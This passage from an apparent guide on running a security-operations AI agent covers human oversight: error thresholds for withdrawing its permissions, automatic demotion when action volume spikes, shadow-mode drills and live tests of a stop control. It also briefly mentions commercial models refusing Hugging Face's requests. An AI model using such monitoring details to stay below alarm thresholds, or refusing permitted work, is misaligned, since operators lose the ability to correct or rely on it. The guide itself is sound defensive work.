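An updated model may be better on average but still miss an attack that the old one caught. Some providers let customers stay on a fixed version for a time, so the team can test the new one before switching. Planting a few attacks every day can reveal an unannounced change to the model.

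A new log source can mislead an agent that worked well before, even if it looks like an improvement. If the login service renames the field that records a user's country, the agent's search may return nothing, and the agent may conclude that the user never logged in from abroad. Bugal recommends testing whether applications still record important events under heavy load, when logs are most likely to have gaps.

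#### Setting the alarm for errors

An error limit has to allow for chance. Suppose people re-examine 100 of the agent's decisions every week and normally find one error. If the team withdraws the permission whenever it finds four or more, the rule will trigger by chance about once a year. If the true error rate jumps to 5%, the rule will trigger in the first week about three times in four. A limit of two errors would catch the jump sooner, but would also trigger by chance in roughly one week out of four.

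CallSphere's vendor blog post *Migrating a security workflow onto Claude Opus agents safely* also suggests demoting an agent automatically when the volume of its actions jumps. This works within minutes, while an audit may take days. An attacker could cause such a jump to get rid of the agent, so the same rule should page a person.

#### Outages and spare capacity

During an outage, fixed playbooks can still handle simple cases. A second model from another provider can also help, as GLM-5.2 did when commercial models refused Hugging Face's requests, but people should approve the backup's actions until it passes its own trial. The team also has to check what happens to temporary blocks. If the block on the clerk's account expires after an hour unless the agent extends it, an outage could let the intruder back in.

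The hardest part of withdrawing autonomy may be finding people to do the work. If the example team had cut its staff to match the 1,800 hours a month that the agent saves, losing the agent would leave it about 60 staff hours short every day. The team could plan for this by arranging emergency help from an outside provider or listing the alert types it would leave unread. Without such a plan, managers will be tempted to leave a faulty agent running.

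### Drills without the agent

A team can work one shift a month without the agent to test whether it can still manage alone. CallSphere recommends that analysts stay able to run the full process, because they will need to during incidents and model updates. The drill should include a planted attack so that the team can time its response from alert to containment. It may reveal problems such as an analyst who no longer has permission to disable accounts, or a log query that no analyst knows how to write.

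During the drill, the agent can keep running in shadow mode, with its verdicts hidden from the analysts. A supervisor who sees the verdicts can step in if the analysts overlook something urgent. Afterwards, the team has cases that people and the agent judged independently, which are better evidence than approvals from analysts who had already read the agent's answer.

Anthropic also advises rehearsing a week with five incidents instead of the usual one. The team can do this in a meeting room, and can make it harder by adding an AI provider outage on the second day. The stop control needs a live test, in which an analyst presses it while the agent has several test actions waiting and checks that none of them runs, either immediately or when the agent restarts.
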